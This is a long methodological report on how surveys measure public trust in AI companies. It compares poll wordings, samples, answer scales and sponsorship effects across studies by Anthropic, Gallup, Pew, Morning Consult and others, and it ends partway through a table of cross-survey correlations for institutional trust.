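# Measuring public trust in AI companies across years and countries

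## What it means to trust an AI company and how a survey tries to measure it

Public trust in AI companies is ordinary people's willingness to rely on the firms that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pollsters estimate it from survey answers, and their published estimates often seem to conflict. For example, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 people in late 2025 and found that 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

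Both figures can be right. Philosophers often describe trust as a three-part relation, which *Measuring trust in social surveys*, a King's College London review of six large cross-country surveys, sums up as "A trusts B to do X". The two polls differ in all three parts. Anthropic surveyed people aged 16 and over, while Gallup interviewed adults. Anthropic asked about AI companies, while Gallup asked about businesses, which include any bank or supermarket that uses the technology. Anthropic also asked about letting companies decide how the technology develops, which gives them more power than expecting businesses to use it responsibly, as Gallup's question did. Finally, Gallup's figure includes everyone who answered "some" as well as "a lot", which is a low threshold for trust.

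Changing only the task in a question can change the result considerably. In the same survey of 3,270 adults, Gallup (2026) found that 41% trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, 14 points more than trusted them to use AI responsibly. That gap is larger than the 12 points between the two headline numbers. The result also depends on who is asked. Among adults under 30, only 20% expressed at least some trust in businesses' use of AI. Yet most of the large surveys that King's College London reviewed name an institution without specifying a task. In its guidelines on measuring trust, the OECD (2017), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, recommends wording that is specific to the situation and notes that stating what an institution should do changes the answers in some cases.

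### Trust and the grounds for it

Researchers on trust in AI most often cite a definition from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and is willing to rely on that whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. Someone who pastes medical records into a chatbot fits this definition well, since they cannot see what the company does with the text. The definition fits less well for someone who has never used a chatbot, because they may still lose a job to AI or fall for a machine-written scam without having chosen to take that risk. For them, trust is closer to a willingness to let the company make decisions without oversight.

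The definition distinguishes trust from predictability, cooperation, and risk-taking. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news. Similarly, a person who confidently expects an AI company to put profit first does not necessarily trust it. People also cooperate with parties they distrust when an outside authority would punish cheating, when little is at stake, or when they have no alternative. Finally, trust is the willingness to take a risk, but whether a trusting person actually takes it also depends on how dangerous the situation looks.

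Mayer and colleagues named three grounds for trusting someone: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability, which surveys more often call "competence", means being able to do the job in question well. It is specific to a field, so a company may build excellent models and be careless about protecting its users' data. Benevolence is concern for the interests of the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is honesty and adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A company that consistently pursued profit at all costs would therefore have integrity only to people who accept that principle.

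Together these qualities make up trustworthiness, but people may see one in a company without seeing the others. Bentley University's *New survey finds disconnect between support for U.S. manufacturing and consumer behavior* (2025) reports that in the 2025 round of Gallup's business survey, 87% of Americans said businesses have the power to improve people's lives, while 43% trusted their intentions. The power to improve lives is only a rough stand-in for competence, but the gap is wide. Mayer and colleagues argued that a perceived lack of any one quality can undermine trust. They added a fourth influence, which is a person's general willingness to trust others. Two respondents with the same opinion of OpenAI may therefore give different answers when a pollster asks whether they trust it.

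A survey item (a single question with its answer options) on whether Google is competent measures a reason for trusting Google, rather than trust itself. A respondent may think Google is competent and still be unwilling to rely on it. Mayer and colleagues thought trust itself was the hardest part of their model to measure, because a questionnaire has to capture the willingness to rely on someone separately from the reasons for it and the behaviour that follows.

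Their model is also limited to one identifiable party trusting another inside an organisation, and it excludes trust in a wider social system. Their example of benevolence is a mentor's attachment to a protégé. No company has that kind of attachment to millions of strangers, so survey researchers who borrow the term broaden it to mean something like concern for the public. That is sensible, but findings about trust in workplaces may not apply to public trust in companies.

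### What trust in an AI company is easily mistaken for

Trust in an AI system is trust in the software, not in the company that makes it. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) analysed trust in AI and trust in major technology companies as separate outcomes, using answers from 11,259 people. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) draws on earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who tied trust in a technology mainly to its usefulness and effectiveness, and trust in the institutions developing it to their perceived intentions and values. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 28.9% of Americans said that generative AI systems can operate in the public's best interest. That figure describes views of the systems, but a reader could mistake it for trust in the industry.

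*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI technology and trust in the AI industry separately in one questionnaire. Respondents said how much they trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. They also said how much they trusted the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. The safety question is about motives and the control question is about competence, and neither makes much sense when asked about software.

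Support for AI development is an opinion about what should happen, and it doesn't require trust in AI companies. A person may want AI research to go faster because it could cure cancer, but trust none of the firms doing it. People can also trust AI companies and want them regulated. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than the public did, and were about as likely as the public to support government involvement.

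A firm's reputation is what people in general think of it, and market researchers track it brand by brand. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, ranked AI tenth for distrust among 198 brand categories, after adjusting for how many people had heard of each. Reputation affects trust because few people have detailed evidence about a company. King's College London, citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill, notes that people then rely on reputation and rules of thumb. But a person can know that a company is well regarded and still not want to depend on it.

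People may be willing to use a product without trusting the company that makes it. Willingness to use is still the most tempting substitute for measuring trust, because usage is easy to count. Laughlin found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while reported use kept rising. Mayer and colleagues' account of cooperation without trust may explain this. An employer may require the tool, or the user may want only a recipe and have little to lose.

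A measure's name does not always show which of these things researchers have measured. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how Americans picture AI, reports a "trust" index made of three beliefs: that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe to use. These beliefs are grounds for trust. The item on positive effects stands for benevolence, although AI could have a positive effect without anyone meaning well. The study separately measures "willingness to adopt", with items on depending on AI's decisions and sharing one's feelings with it. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, these adoption items are closer to trust than the trust index is.

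### How a respondent arrives at an answer

Answering a survey question takes several mental steps, and each can go wrong. In *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, Roger Tourangeau divided the process into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, making a judgment and selecting a response. These steps can be tested on the question behind the 27% figure, which Bentley University prints as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?"

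Respondents may understand the same question differently. One may take "businesses" to mean OpenAI, and another may think of a company that uses a chatbot in its call centre. "Responsibly" could refer to privacy, jobs or the risk of human extinction. Tourangeau cited studies in which people with different backgrounds interpreted even common terms differently. Earlier questions also affect how people interpret later ones. Respondents who have just answered a question about their marriage sometimes leave it out when they answer a general question about happiness. Similarly, people who have just rated AI companies might leave them out when they rate technology companies.

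To answer a survey question, respondents have to recall relevant information. Tourangeau's example was a question about visits to a doctor, which has a factual answer that respondents may not remember. When the question is about an AI company, most people have only a few things to recall, such as a news story, an afternoon with a chatbot, or the face of a chief executive. They may also attribute one company's data leak to another.

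At the judging stage, the respondent has to form an opinion from what they have recalled, perhaps for the first time. King's College London cites research on attitudes to experts suggesting that citizens may not hold stable, well-formed opinions on the matter. Their judgment then depends on what comes to mind most easily, which could be different a week later.

When selecting a response, people have to fit their opinion to the options on offer. They also shade their answers to avoid embarrassment or to please an interviewer. The options can also group together people who think differently. King's College London distinguishes mistrust, a sceptical attitude, from distrust, a belief that someone is behaving unethically, but both fall at the low end of the usual scale. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* offered "no", "not sure" and "yes" for its items on safety and control, and scored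 them 1, 4 and 7. A respondent who answered "not sure" because they knew nothing about AI companies therefore counted as trusting them moderately.

Respondents do not always go through every step, and some choose an answer before the question is over. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found the model still productive but in need of an account of motivation, since many people settle for an answer that is good enough, and an account of the interview as a kind of conversation.

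### The vocabulary for judging a measure

Trust is a latent variable, meaning something that researchers cannot observe and have to infer from answers. A simple way to picture a single answer is as a sum:

answer = trust + bias + noise

Noise is random variation in answers, caused for example by the respondent's mood or a misread word. Bias pushes answers consistently in one direction, as when a question makes people think of job losses. Combining several items into one score, called a scale, cancels out some of the noise but does not remove a bias that the items share. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, refined their items through a pilot survey and 68 interviews, then tested them on 934 people. The final scale has ten items in three related groups: instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust. These groups do not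 correspond one for one to competence, benevolence and integrity, and the authors note that existing measures differ in what they count as trust.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. If people rate Anthropic this week and again next week, with no news in between, their ratings should be close. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it captures. A question may be perfectly reliable and still invalid, for instance if it steadily records how much people enjoy ChatGPT under the label of trust in OpenAI. González and Smith (2017), in *The accuracy of measures of institutional trust in household surveys*, tested reliability by comparing results between surveys and between waves of the same survey. They found validity harder to test. For trust, no register exists of the true values. Researchers instead collect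 several kinds of indirect evidence:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | An example with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The question makes sense to respondents | Few people skip an item about Google's use of AI |
| Content validity | The items cover every relevant aspect of trust | A scale asks about honesty as well as technical skill |
| Construct validity | The measure relates to other variables as theory predicts | People who think a company lies report less trust in it |
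| Convergent validity | Different measures of the same thing agree | Two trust scales rank the same companies alike |
| Discriminant validity | The measure is distinct from measures of related things | Scores do more than repeat people's trust in big business |
| Criterion validity | The measure predicts outcomes that it ought to predict | People with high scores let the company keep their chats |

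Criterion validity is hard to establish. King's College London cites an experiment by Glaeser and colleagues in which survey questions about trust in other people only weakly predicted trusting behaviour.

A survey needs suitable respondents as well as valid questions. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which lets statisticians calculate how much error chance alone is likely to have caused. Bentley-Gallup's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* (2024) explains that Gallup recruits its panel this way, through random telephone and address sampling. An opt-in panel instead consists of people who signed up to take surveys. Anthropic's respondents came from such a panel, run by the polling firm YouGov, which set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity and weighted the results to match the population. Weighting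 can correct for a shortage of older people but not for a trait that nobody recorded, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than the rest of the population.

Researchers can measure changes in trust with a repeated cross-section, which asks different people the same questions each time, or a panel study, which returns to the same people. (The word "panel" in "opt-in panel" refers only to the pool of recruits.) A panel study can show how many people gained or lost trust, while a repeated cross-section shows only the net change. If trust in AI companies falls from 31% to 27% between two cross-sections, 4% of people may have lost their trust while nobody gained any, or 14% may have lost it while 10% gained it.

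*Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and survey answers, points out that a gap between the old and the young may reflect a true difference, a difference in how they go about answering, or an unknown mixture of the two. The same holds for gaps between countries and years. Researchers use the term measurement invariance for the property that people with equal trust give equal answers wherever and whenever they take the survey.

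### Why more trust is not always better

AI companies have an interest in higher trust ratings, but higher ratings are good news only if the companies deserve them. Mayer and colleagues describe people who repeatedly trust in situations where most others would agree that trust is unwarranted, which is commonly called blind trust. If an AI company concealed serious failures and its ratings rose, the public would be worse informed and more exposed to harm. Trusting too little is also a mistake, because people who refuse a safe and useful service from a careful company miss its benefits.

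Low trust is also not evidence of bad conduct. According to King's College London, O'Neill argues that low ratings don't show that people are actively refusing to trust or that trustworthiness has declined, and that they may be better described as a "culture of suspicion".

To judge whether trust in a company is warranted, researchers need a measure of that trust and separate evidence of how the company behaves, such as audits, court findings or a record of kept and broken promises. Both must concern the same task. For example, researchers could compare people's trust that a company will protect its users' data with that company's history of leaks. A general rating of "trust in tech" is too broad to compare with any specific evidence.

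## The questions pollsters ask about AI companies and why the answers differ

Researchers asked Americans about trust in AI developers years before ChatGPT came out. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 adults and printed their questions and results in Appendix B of their report. One question asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to "develop AI in the best interests of the public". Respondents rated tech companies as a group, five well-known firms individually, and a non-profit, with OpenAI given as the example. About 44% had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in tech companies, but only 19% had that much confidence in Facebook.

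Pollsters have not settled on a standard question since then. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies of attitudes to AI. It concludes that results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. It also finds that researchers don't use validated measures, meaning questions already tested, often enough.

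### Nine questions side by side

The table below lists nine questions, with the object of each (whom the respondent is asked to trust) and its task (what the respondent would trust them to do). Several come from pollsters not yet mentioned. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington. *National AI Toplines* (2025) comes from Demand Progress, an American advocacy group. Good Morning America reported a poll by the broadcaster CNN. The business channel CNBC and the Generation Lab, a firm that polls young people, asked about nine leading figures in AI, and TechSpot published the share who trusted each. Words in quotation marks come from the questions and answer options.

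| Object | Task | Answers and result | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, November to December 2025 | Anthropic |
| AI companies | Use AI responsibly | 14 points more say they cannot be trusted than say they can | 1,048 adults, May 2026 | Laughlin |
| Companies developing AI tools | Do what is best for their users | 69% trust them "a little" or "not at all" | Americans, June 2026 | CNN, in Good Morning America |
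| "Technology companies developing AI systems" | "Adequately prioritize safety" | 12% trust, 70% distrust, 19% neither | 2,257 likely voters, November 2025 | Demand Progress |
| US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have not too much confidence or none | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Businesses | "Use artificial intelligence responsibly" | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" | 3,270 adults, May 2026 | Gallup |
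| Tech companies | "Develop AI in the best interests of the public" | 44% have "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence | 674 adults, published 2019 | Zhang and Dafoe |
| Named AI brands | Do the right thing | "A lot" or "some" trust: OpenAI 32%, Anthropic 17% | 700 to 5,000 surveys per brand each month, March and April 2026 | Laughlin |
| Nine named leaders | Act responsibly on AI | 24% trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic | People aged 18 to 34, August 2026 | CNBC and Generation Lab, in TechSpot |

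A tenth question comes from YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), a one-question poll from November whose title is the question's wording. Respondents rate trustworthiness rather than trust, and because the question specifies no task, they decide for themselves what the leaders should be trustworthy about.

Chance cannot account for the spread in the table. Anthropic's figure is 15%, with a national margin of sampling error of 0.6 percentage points, while at most 41% could have expressed confidence in Pew's survey. The difference must come from the questions, the samples or the dates. Comparing two polls rarely shows which of these mattered, because polls tend to differ in several ways at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording with a randomised experiment, in which they show two wordings to randomly chosen halves of the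 same sample. Any gap larger than chance would produce is then due to the wording.

### The object: a category, a firm or a person

Zhang and Dafoe's survey works as an experiment on how the organisation named affects the answer, because each respondent rated only five organisations, drawn at random from a list of 15. The people who rated Facebook therefore differed only by chance from those who rated Microsoft, yet 44% had confidence in Microsoft, 25 points more than in Facebook. "Tech companies" also scored 44%, which equalled the highest score among the five tech firms on the list and was well above their average of 36%. Confidence in a category can therefore differ from average confidence in its best-known members.

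A category can also receive a lower trust rating than the firms in it. Laughlin found that distrust exceeded trust by 14 points when Morning Consult asked about AI companies, while trust exceeded distrust by 8.5 points for the average of ten AI brands. The comparison is imperfect because the company question was about using AI responsibly and the brand question was about doing the right thing. The brand question also offered "don't know", which 58% of respondents chose for the average brand, and this limits how far the balance of trust can move from zero.

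Pew asks about confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", which covers both companies that develop AI, such as OpenAI, and companies that use it, such as a bank that has installed a chatbot. Survey methodologists call such a question double-barrelled. A respondent who trusts banks to use AI carefully but does not trust OpenAI to develop it carefully cannot answer accurately.

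### What respondents take "AI" to mean

The word "AI" could affect the answers. Zhang and Dafoe tested this by showing each respondent one of three statements at random, saying that careful management is required for AI, for robots, or for AI and robots together. 84% agreed with the statement about AI, and 82% with the one about robots. The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.146, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in seven). This is weak evidence about trust in companies, because the statements didn't mention companies and nearly everyone with an opinion agreed with each version, which left little room for the wording to matter.

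A second experiment in the same survey shows that people do attach different meanings to the words. Each respondent saw one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and ticked the products they thought used it. Of those who saw "AI", 40% ticked industrial robots, compared with 68% of those who saw "robotics". The term made a significant difference for nine of the ten products (Zhang and Dafoe, *Appendix C*). Only 36% thought that Google Search used AI. Many respondents at the time would therefore probably not have thought of Google's main product when answering a question about AI.

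Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes an October 2025 study in which 500 US adults responded to a statement from an Ipsos poll: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools.

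People's answers varied more with the consequences they had considered than with the product. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concluded that what people were thinking about determined their answer. Its data can't establish that, because it did not assign people to either way of thinking. Someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify an answer they had just given. Also, only about 180 people were in the group that considered society.

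The replication did not closely match the original either. Second Raven found that 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, whereas it gives Ipsos's 2025 result as 42% and 41%. Still, the finding suggests that surveys about AI companies could be improved cheaply by following the trust question with an open one asking which companies and consequences came to mind.

### The task: from doing right by users to deciding for everyone

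Customers might expect a company, at the least, to do what is best for its users. As the previous section noted, what Anthropic asked about would give companies much more power. That may explain its low figure, though the only evidence for this is a comparison between polls.

Zhang and Dafoe provide better evidence because they asked the same 2,000 people about two tasks. Respondents first rated their confidence in organisations to develop AI in the public interest, then rated a second random selection of organisations on managing "the development and use of AI". Confidence in Google was 39% for developing AI and 33% for managing it. Confidence in Microsoft fell from 44% to 38%, and in tech companies in general from 44% to 42%, while confidence in Facebook rose slightly, from 19% to 21%. Everyone answered the management question second, so the order of the questions could also explain these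 differences. The drops are also small compared with the 14-point difference between tasks in Gallup's results, described in the previous section.

A single word in a question can raise the standard that companies must meet to be trusted. Demand Progress asked whether technology companies "adequately" prioritise safety, so a respondent who thinks the companies make some effort, but not enough, should answer "distrust". The same respondent might tell Gallup that they have "some" trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

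### Where the line between trust and distrust falls

Most pollsters offer four degrees of trust and then add two of them together for the headline. The choice of which two to add can decide the story. Laughlin reports answers to the question of how much people trust AI, which concerns the technology rather than its makers:

| Answer | Share in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trust a lot | 15% |
| Trust some | 22% |
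| Trust a little | 27% |
| Do not trust at all | 36% |

Laughlin adds the last two rows and writes that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI. Someone who added the first three rows could write that nearly two-thirds of Americans trust AI at least a little. Both summaries are accurate, but people who chose "trust a little" may not consider themselves distrustful. CNN's 69% also combines "a little" with "not at all".

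Different answer labels sometimes produce similar results. In February 2026, 35% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI at least "a fair amount", and in May, 37% told Morning Consult that they trusted it "a lot" or "some". Other differences between the polls may have cancelled out the effect of the labels.

Some answer options change what a question measures. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks how much of the time people think they can trust AI-generated information, with options from "almost all of the time" to "hardly ever". The answers show how often people expect AI to be right, not whether they trust the companies that make it.

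Demand Progress offered a choice between trust and distrust, which gives a clear headline but doesn't separate mild doubt from hostility. A question with four degrees of trust does, as long as the pollster publishes the share for each degree and not only the combined figure.

### The middle option and the Our World in Data comparison

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five national surveys for Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford. All five concerned AI itself rather than the companies that make it. In every survey, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one, but the gap varied greatly, partly because some surveys offered a middle answer.

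In one of the five, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% expected more good than harm, and only 11% gave any other answer. The positive share was nearly four times as high as in Pew's survey.

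The middle option probably explains only part of this. Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey, compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's. Those shares would be similar if the middle option had drawn people evenly from both sides. To match Quinnipiac's result, about three-quarters of Pew's middle group would have to lean positive. The questions also differ in meaning, since a person can worry about a technology they expect to do more good than harm.

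In spring 2026, YouGov avoided the problem of reducing people's feelings to a single balance by letting them choose several from a list. Among adult citizens, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical"; the list also included "curious". These percentages can't be compared with Pew's, because one person could choose all three.

Roser's comparison supports the claim that Americans are more negative than positive about AI, because answers to five differently worded questions all lean that way. It does not show how much more negative they are. It also does not show that Americans distrust AI companies, since none of the five questions was about that.

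He also points out that Pew changed its wording. In 2021, Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and about twice as many people were mainly concerned as were mainly excited. By 2026, when Pew asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)", the ratio was more than five to one. Pew presents the results as one trend. Opinion probably did become more negative, but the new wording could explain part of the increase.

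A middle answer is also hard to interpret. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey cited in the previous section, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked people whether generative AI systems "are designed to operate with the public's best interest". Some 29% agreed, 42% disagreed, and 30% chose "neither agree nor disagree". That last group could include people who see both good and bad intentions, have never thought about the question, or want to finish the survey quickly. The word "designed" also brings in the designers' intentions, whereas the report's summary describes the question as being about whether the systems "can operate" in the public's interest.

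### "Don't know" answers and a worked example

Many people have no opinion of a particular AI company. Pollsters choose whether to offer them a "don't know" option and, if they do, whether to keep those answers in the total. Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew often offers "not sure" in surveys about AI, and that roughly a fifth of people choose it on some questions.

People are more likely to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar organisations. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, which randomly assigned the organisations each person rated, 13% gave this answer about Google and 23% about a non-profit such as OpenAI. The gap appeared even though respondents could read a short explanation of OpenAI by moving the mouse over its name.

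Morning Consult's figures for two companies show how much the treatment of these answers can matter. The calculation uses a simple formula:

share among people with an opinion = share among everyone ÷ (1 − share answering "don't know")

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a lot or some | 32% | 17% |
| Trust not much or not at all | 23% | 9% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 44% | 73% |
| Trust, with "don't know" included | 32% | 17% |
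| Trust, with "don't know" excluded | 32 ÷ 55 = 58% | 17 ÷ 26 = 65% |

(The divisors are the sums of the first two rows, because the published percentages are rounded and do not always add up to 100.) Almost twice as many people trust OpenAI as trust Anthropic when all respondents are counted, but Anthropic leads by 7 points when "don't know" answers are excluded. Rounding cannot have caused the reversal, because Anthropic would still lead by about 62% to 60% even if every rounding error had favoured OpenAI.

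The first percentage estimates how much of the public trusts the company now. The second estimates how people who have formed an opinion judge it, and for Anthropic these are only about a quarter of adults. They may be unusual, for example because they follow technology news, so the other three-quarters might not divide the same way once they had heard of the company. Depending on how many of the undecided came to trust Anthropic, the first percentage would be between 17% (none of them) and 90% (all of them). The equivalent range for OpenAI is 32% to 76%.

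Anthropic included "don't know" answers in the total for its own survey, which lowers its 15% figure. Excluding those answers would raise the figure to Gallup's 27% only if 44% of Anthropic's respondents had answered "don't know". If 20% had, it would rise to only 19%.

Leaving out the option to give no opinion has the opposite effect, because the poll then counts people who know nothing about the subject as having an opinion. In the CNBC and Generation Lab poll, 24% of young adults trusted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to act responsibly on AI. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four did not trust him. These shares add up to about 100%, so the poll apparently gave people no way to say that they had never heard of him. When Morning Consult let American adults say they had no opinion of Anthropic,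 73% did so.

Young adults may know more about AI executives than their elders do, and a person is not a brand. Even so, many of those who distrusted Amodei were probably expressing a view of AI leaders in general. The results for the other executives fit that explanation. Gizmodo reports distrust of about 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft and about 70% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a narrow range for two men with such different public profiles. (News reports of the poll also disagree with each other. Gizmodo gives about 75% distrust for Sam Altman of OpenAI, and The News International gives roughly 70%.)

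### Agreeing with statements, and the order of questions

Some surveys print a statement and ask whether people agree. The difficulty is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever they claim. Eom and colleagues' survey contains a pair of opposite statements on which to check for it. They asked 2,519 adults whether using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and also whether it will make life worse. If people treated the statements as exact opposites, the share agreeing with one would equal the share disagreeing with the other:

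| | Agree that life will be better or worse | Disagree with the opposite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view | 45% | 35% |
| Negative view | 35% | 26% |

Both views got about 10 points more support when people could express them by agreeing with a statement rather than disagreeing with one. This may reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Or some people may have sincerely agreed with both statements because they expect AI to improve life in some ways and worsen it in others. Showing each statement to a random half of the sample would measure how much the headline result depends on whether the statement is positive or negative, but it would not distinguish between these explanations.

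Lists of statements can mislead in a similar way, because people who don't endorse a statement may not believe its opposite. In Laughlin's survey, 12% of adults agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that people who are not trustworthy run these companies. At least 60% therefore endorsed neither statement. Questions of the form "How much do you trust…", such as Gallup's, don't present one side's view for respondents to endorse.

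As the previous section explained, earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. Demand Progress asked about trust before regulation, so the regulation questions could not affect the answers about trust. Zhang and Dafoe asked about global risks and support for AI before asking about trust in companies, which may have made some respondents think of disasters. However, they chose each respondent's list of organisations at random, so that no firm always appeared beside the same rivals.

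Pew reverses the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" for some respondents and always puts the middle answer last. Reversing the order spreads any advantage of coming first across both options, but readers can't tell how large that advantage is unless the pollster publishes results separately for each order. Because the middle answer is always last, its position could have affected the share of people who chose it (37%).

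### Lists that rank institutions

A ranking seems to avoid these problems, because everyone answers the same question about each institution. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies came last for trust to make decisions about AI, with 15%. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. In Laughlin's, AI companies ranked above government:

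| Institution | Trusted to make decisions about AI (Anthropic) | Trusted to use AI responsibly, minus not trusted (Laughlin) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 15% | −14 |
| State and local government | 19% | −22 |
| Federal government | 20% | −28 |

The different tasks could plausibly explain why the answers differ. People may think a government would use AI badly but still prefer government rules to letting companies write their own. However, when Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey asked about managing AI, a task close to the one in Anthropic's survey, 42% had confidence in tech companies and only 27% in the federal government. The reversal could be due to the change from asking about tech companies to asking about AI companies, a possible change in the answer options, or several years of news between the surveys.

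An institution's rank also depends on which others are on the list. "Independent experts" have an advantage because the word "independent" is itself favourable. If Anthropic had included social media platforms in its list, AI companies might not have come last. In Laughlin's longer list, they ranked above social media platforms, news organisations and Hollywood, and below banks and retailers. The percentages are therefore more informative than the rank, especially when another survey has asked the same question about the same institutions.

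### When the company being judged pays for the survey

Anthropic is one of the AI companies its own survey asked about. A funder in that position can influence the result by choosing a favourable question, adding less popular institutions to the list, or publishing only the findings it likes. Respondents who know which company is paying may also answer more politely or use the survey to complain.

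The 15% figure shows no sign of bias in favor of AI companies. It was the lowest for any institution that Anthropic tested, and the company put it among its main findings. But a low figure could also serve Anthropic's interests, because public distrust of the industry strengthens the case for the rules it proposes in the same announcement, which are mandatory safety testing and government powers over dangerous AI. An advocacy group such as Demand Progress has its own reasons to want evidence that the public distrusts technology companies.

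The two organisations nevertheless found similar levels of trust, 15% and 12%. This makes it less likely that either funder's interests produced its result, although their questions were too different for a proper test. To measure the effect of sponsorship, a pollster would have to ask everyone the same question and tell a random half who was paying. Until someone does this for AI companies, readers can at least check whether a funder has published its exact questions. Demand Progress printed its trust question in full, and Pew published its whole questionnaire, but Anthropic's announcement only paraphrases the question behind its 15%.

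## Which questions about trust in institutions have passed tests of accuracy

Since the 1950s, survey researchers have asked people how much they trust governments, parliaments and courts, and they have repeated some of the questions often enough to test them. Pollsters who ask about AI companies can borrow these questions and learn from the tests where each one works and fails. Many of the tests come from the OECD, which published its guidelines on measuring trust and González and Smith's study of accuracy in 2017. It has since run its own Trust Survey three times. In the latest round, 40% of people in member countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had low trust or none, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026).

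### The wording of the main questions

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Trust Survey | "How much do you trust each of the following?", with a list that includes the national government, the police and the news media | 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), or "don't know" |
| European Social Survey (ESS) | How much the respondent personally trusts each institution on a list, such as parliament, political parties and politicians | 0 (no trust at all) to 10 (complete trust) |
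| World Values Survey (WVS) | "How much confidence" the respondent has in each organisation on a list | "A great deal", "quite a lot", "not very much", "none at all" |
| Gallup World Poll | "Do you have confidence in each of the following, or not?" | Yes or no |
| US General Social Survey (GSS) | How much confidence the respondent has in "the people running these institutions" | "A great deal", "only some", "hardly any" |
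| American National Election Studies (ANES) | How often people can "trust the government in Washington to do what is right" | Traditionally "just about always", "most of the time", "only some of the time" |

The OECD took its question's wording and 0-to-10 scale from the ESS, so test results for one question largely apply to the other. The OECD guidelines recommend such a scale because it leaves room for answers to vary and is easy to translate. The ANES question is one of a set whose other items ask whether the government wastes tax money, whether a few big interests run it, and whether many of its officials are crooked.

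Some of these questions use the word "trust" and others "confidence". The choice seems to matter little in English. King's College London cites research by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which the two words produced almost indistinguishable results. A more important difference is that the GSS asks about the people who run an institution, while the OECD and the WVS ask about the institution itself.

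### Agreement between surveys and between years

If two surveys measure the same thing reliably, countries that score high in one should score high in the other. Researchers summarise this with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of results rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The OECD compared its 2021 results with those of four other surveys, including Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll:

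| Object of trust | ESS, 2018–19 | WVS, 2017–20 | Gallup World Poll, 2021 | Eurobarometer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| National parliament | 0.81 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Courts | – | 0.77 | 0.85 | – |
| Political parties | 0.89 | 0.64 | – | – |

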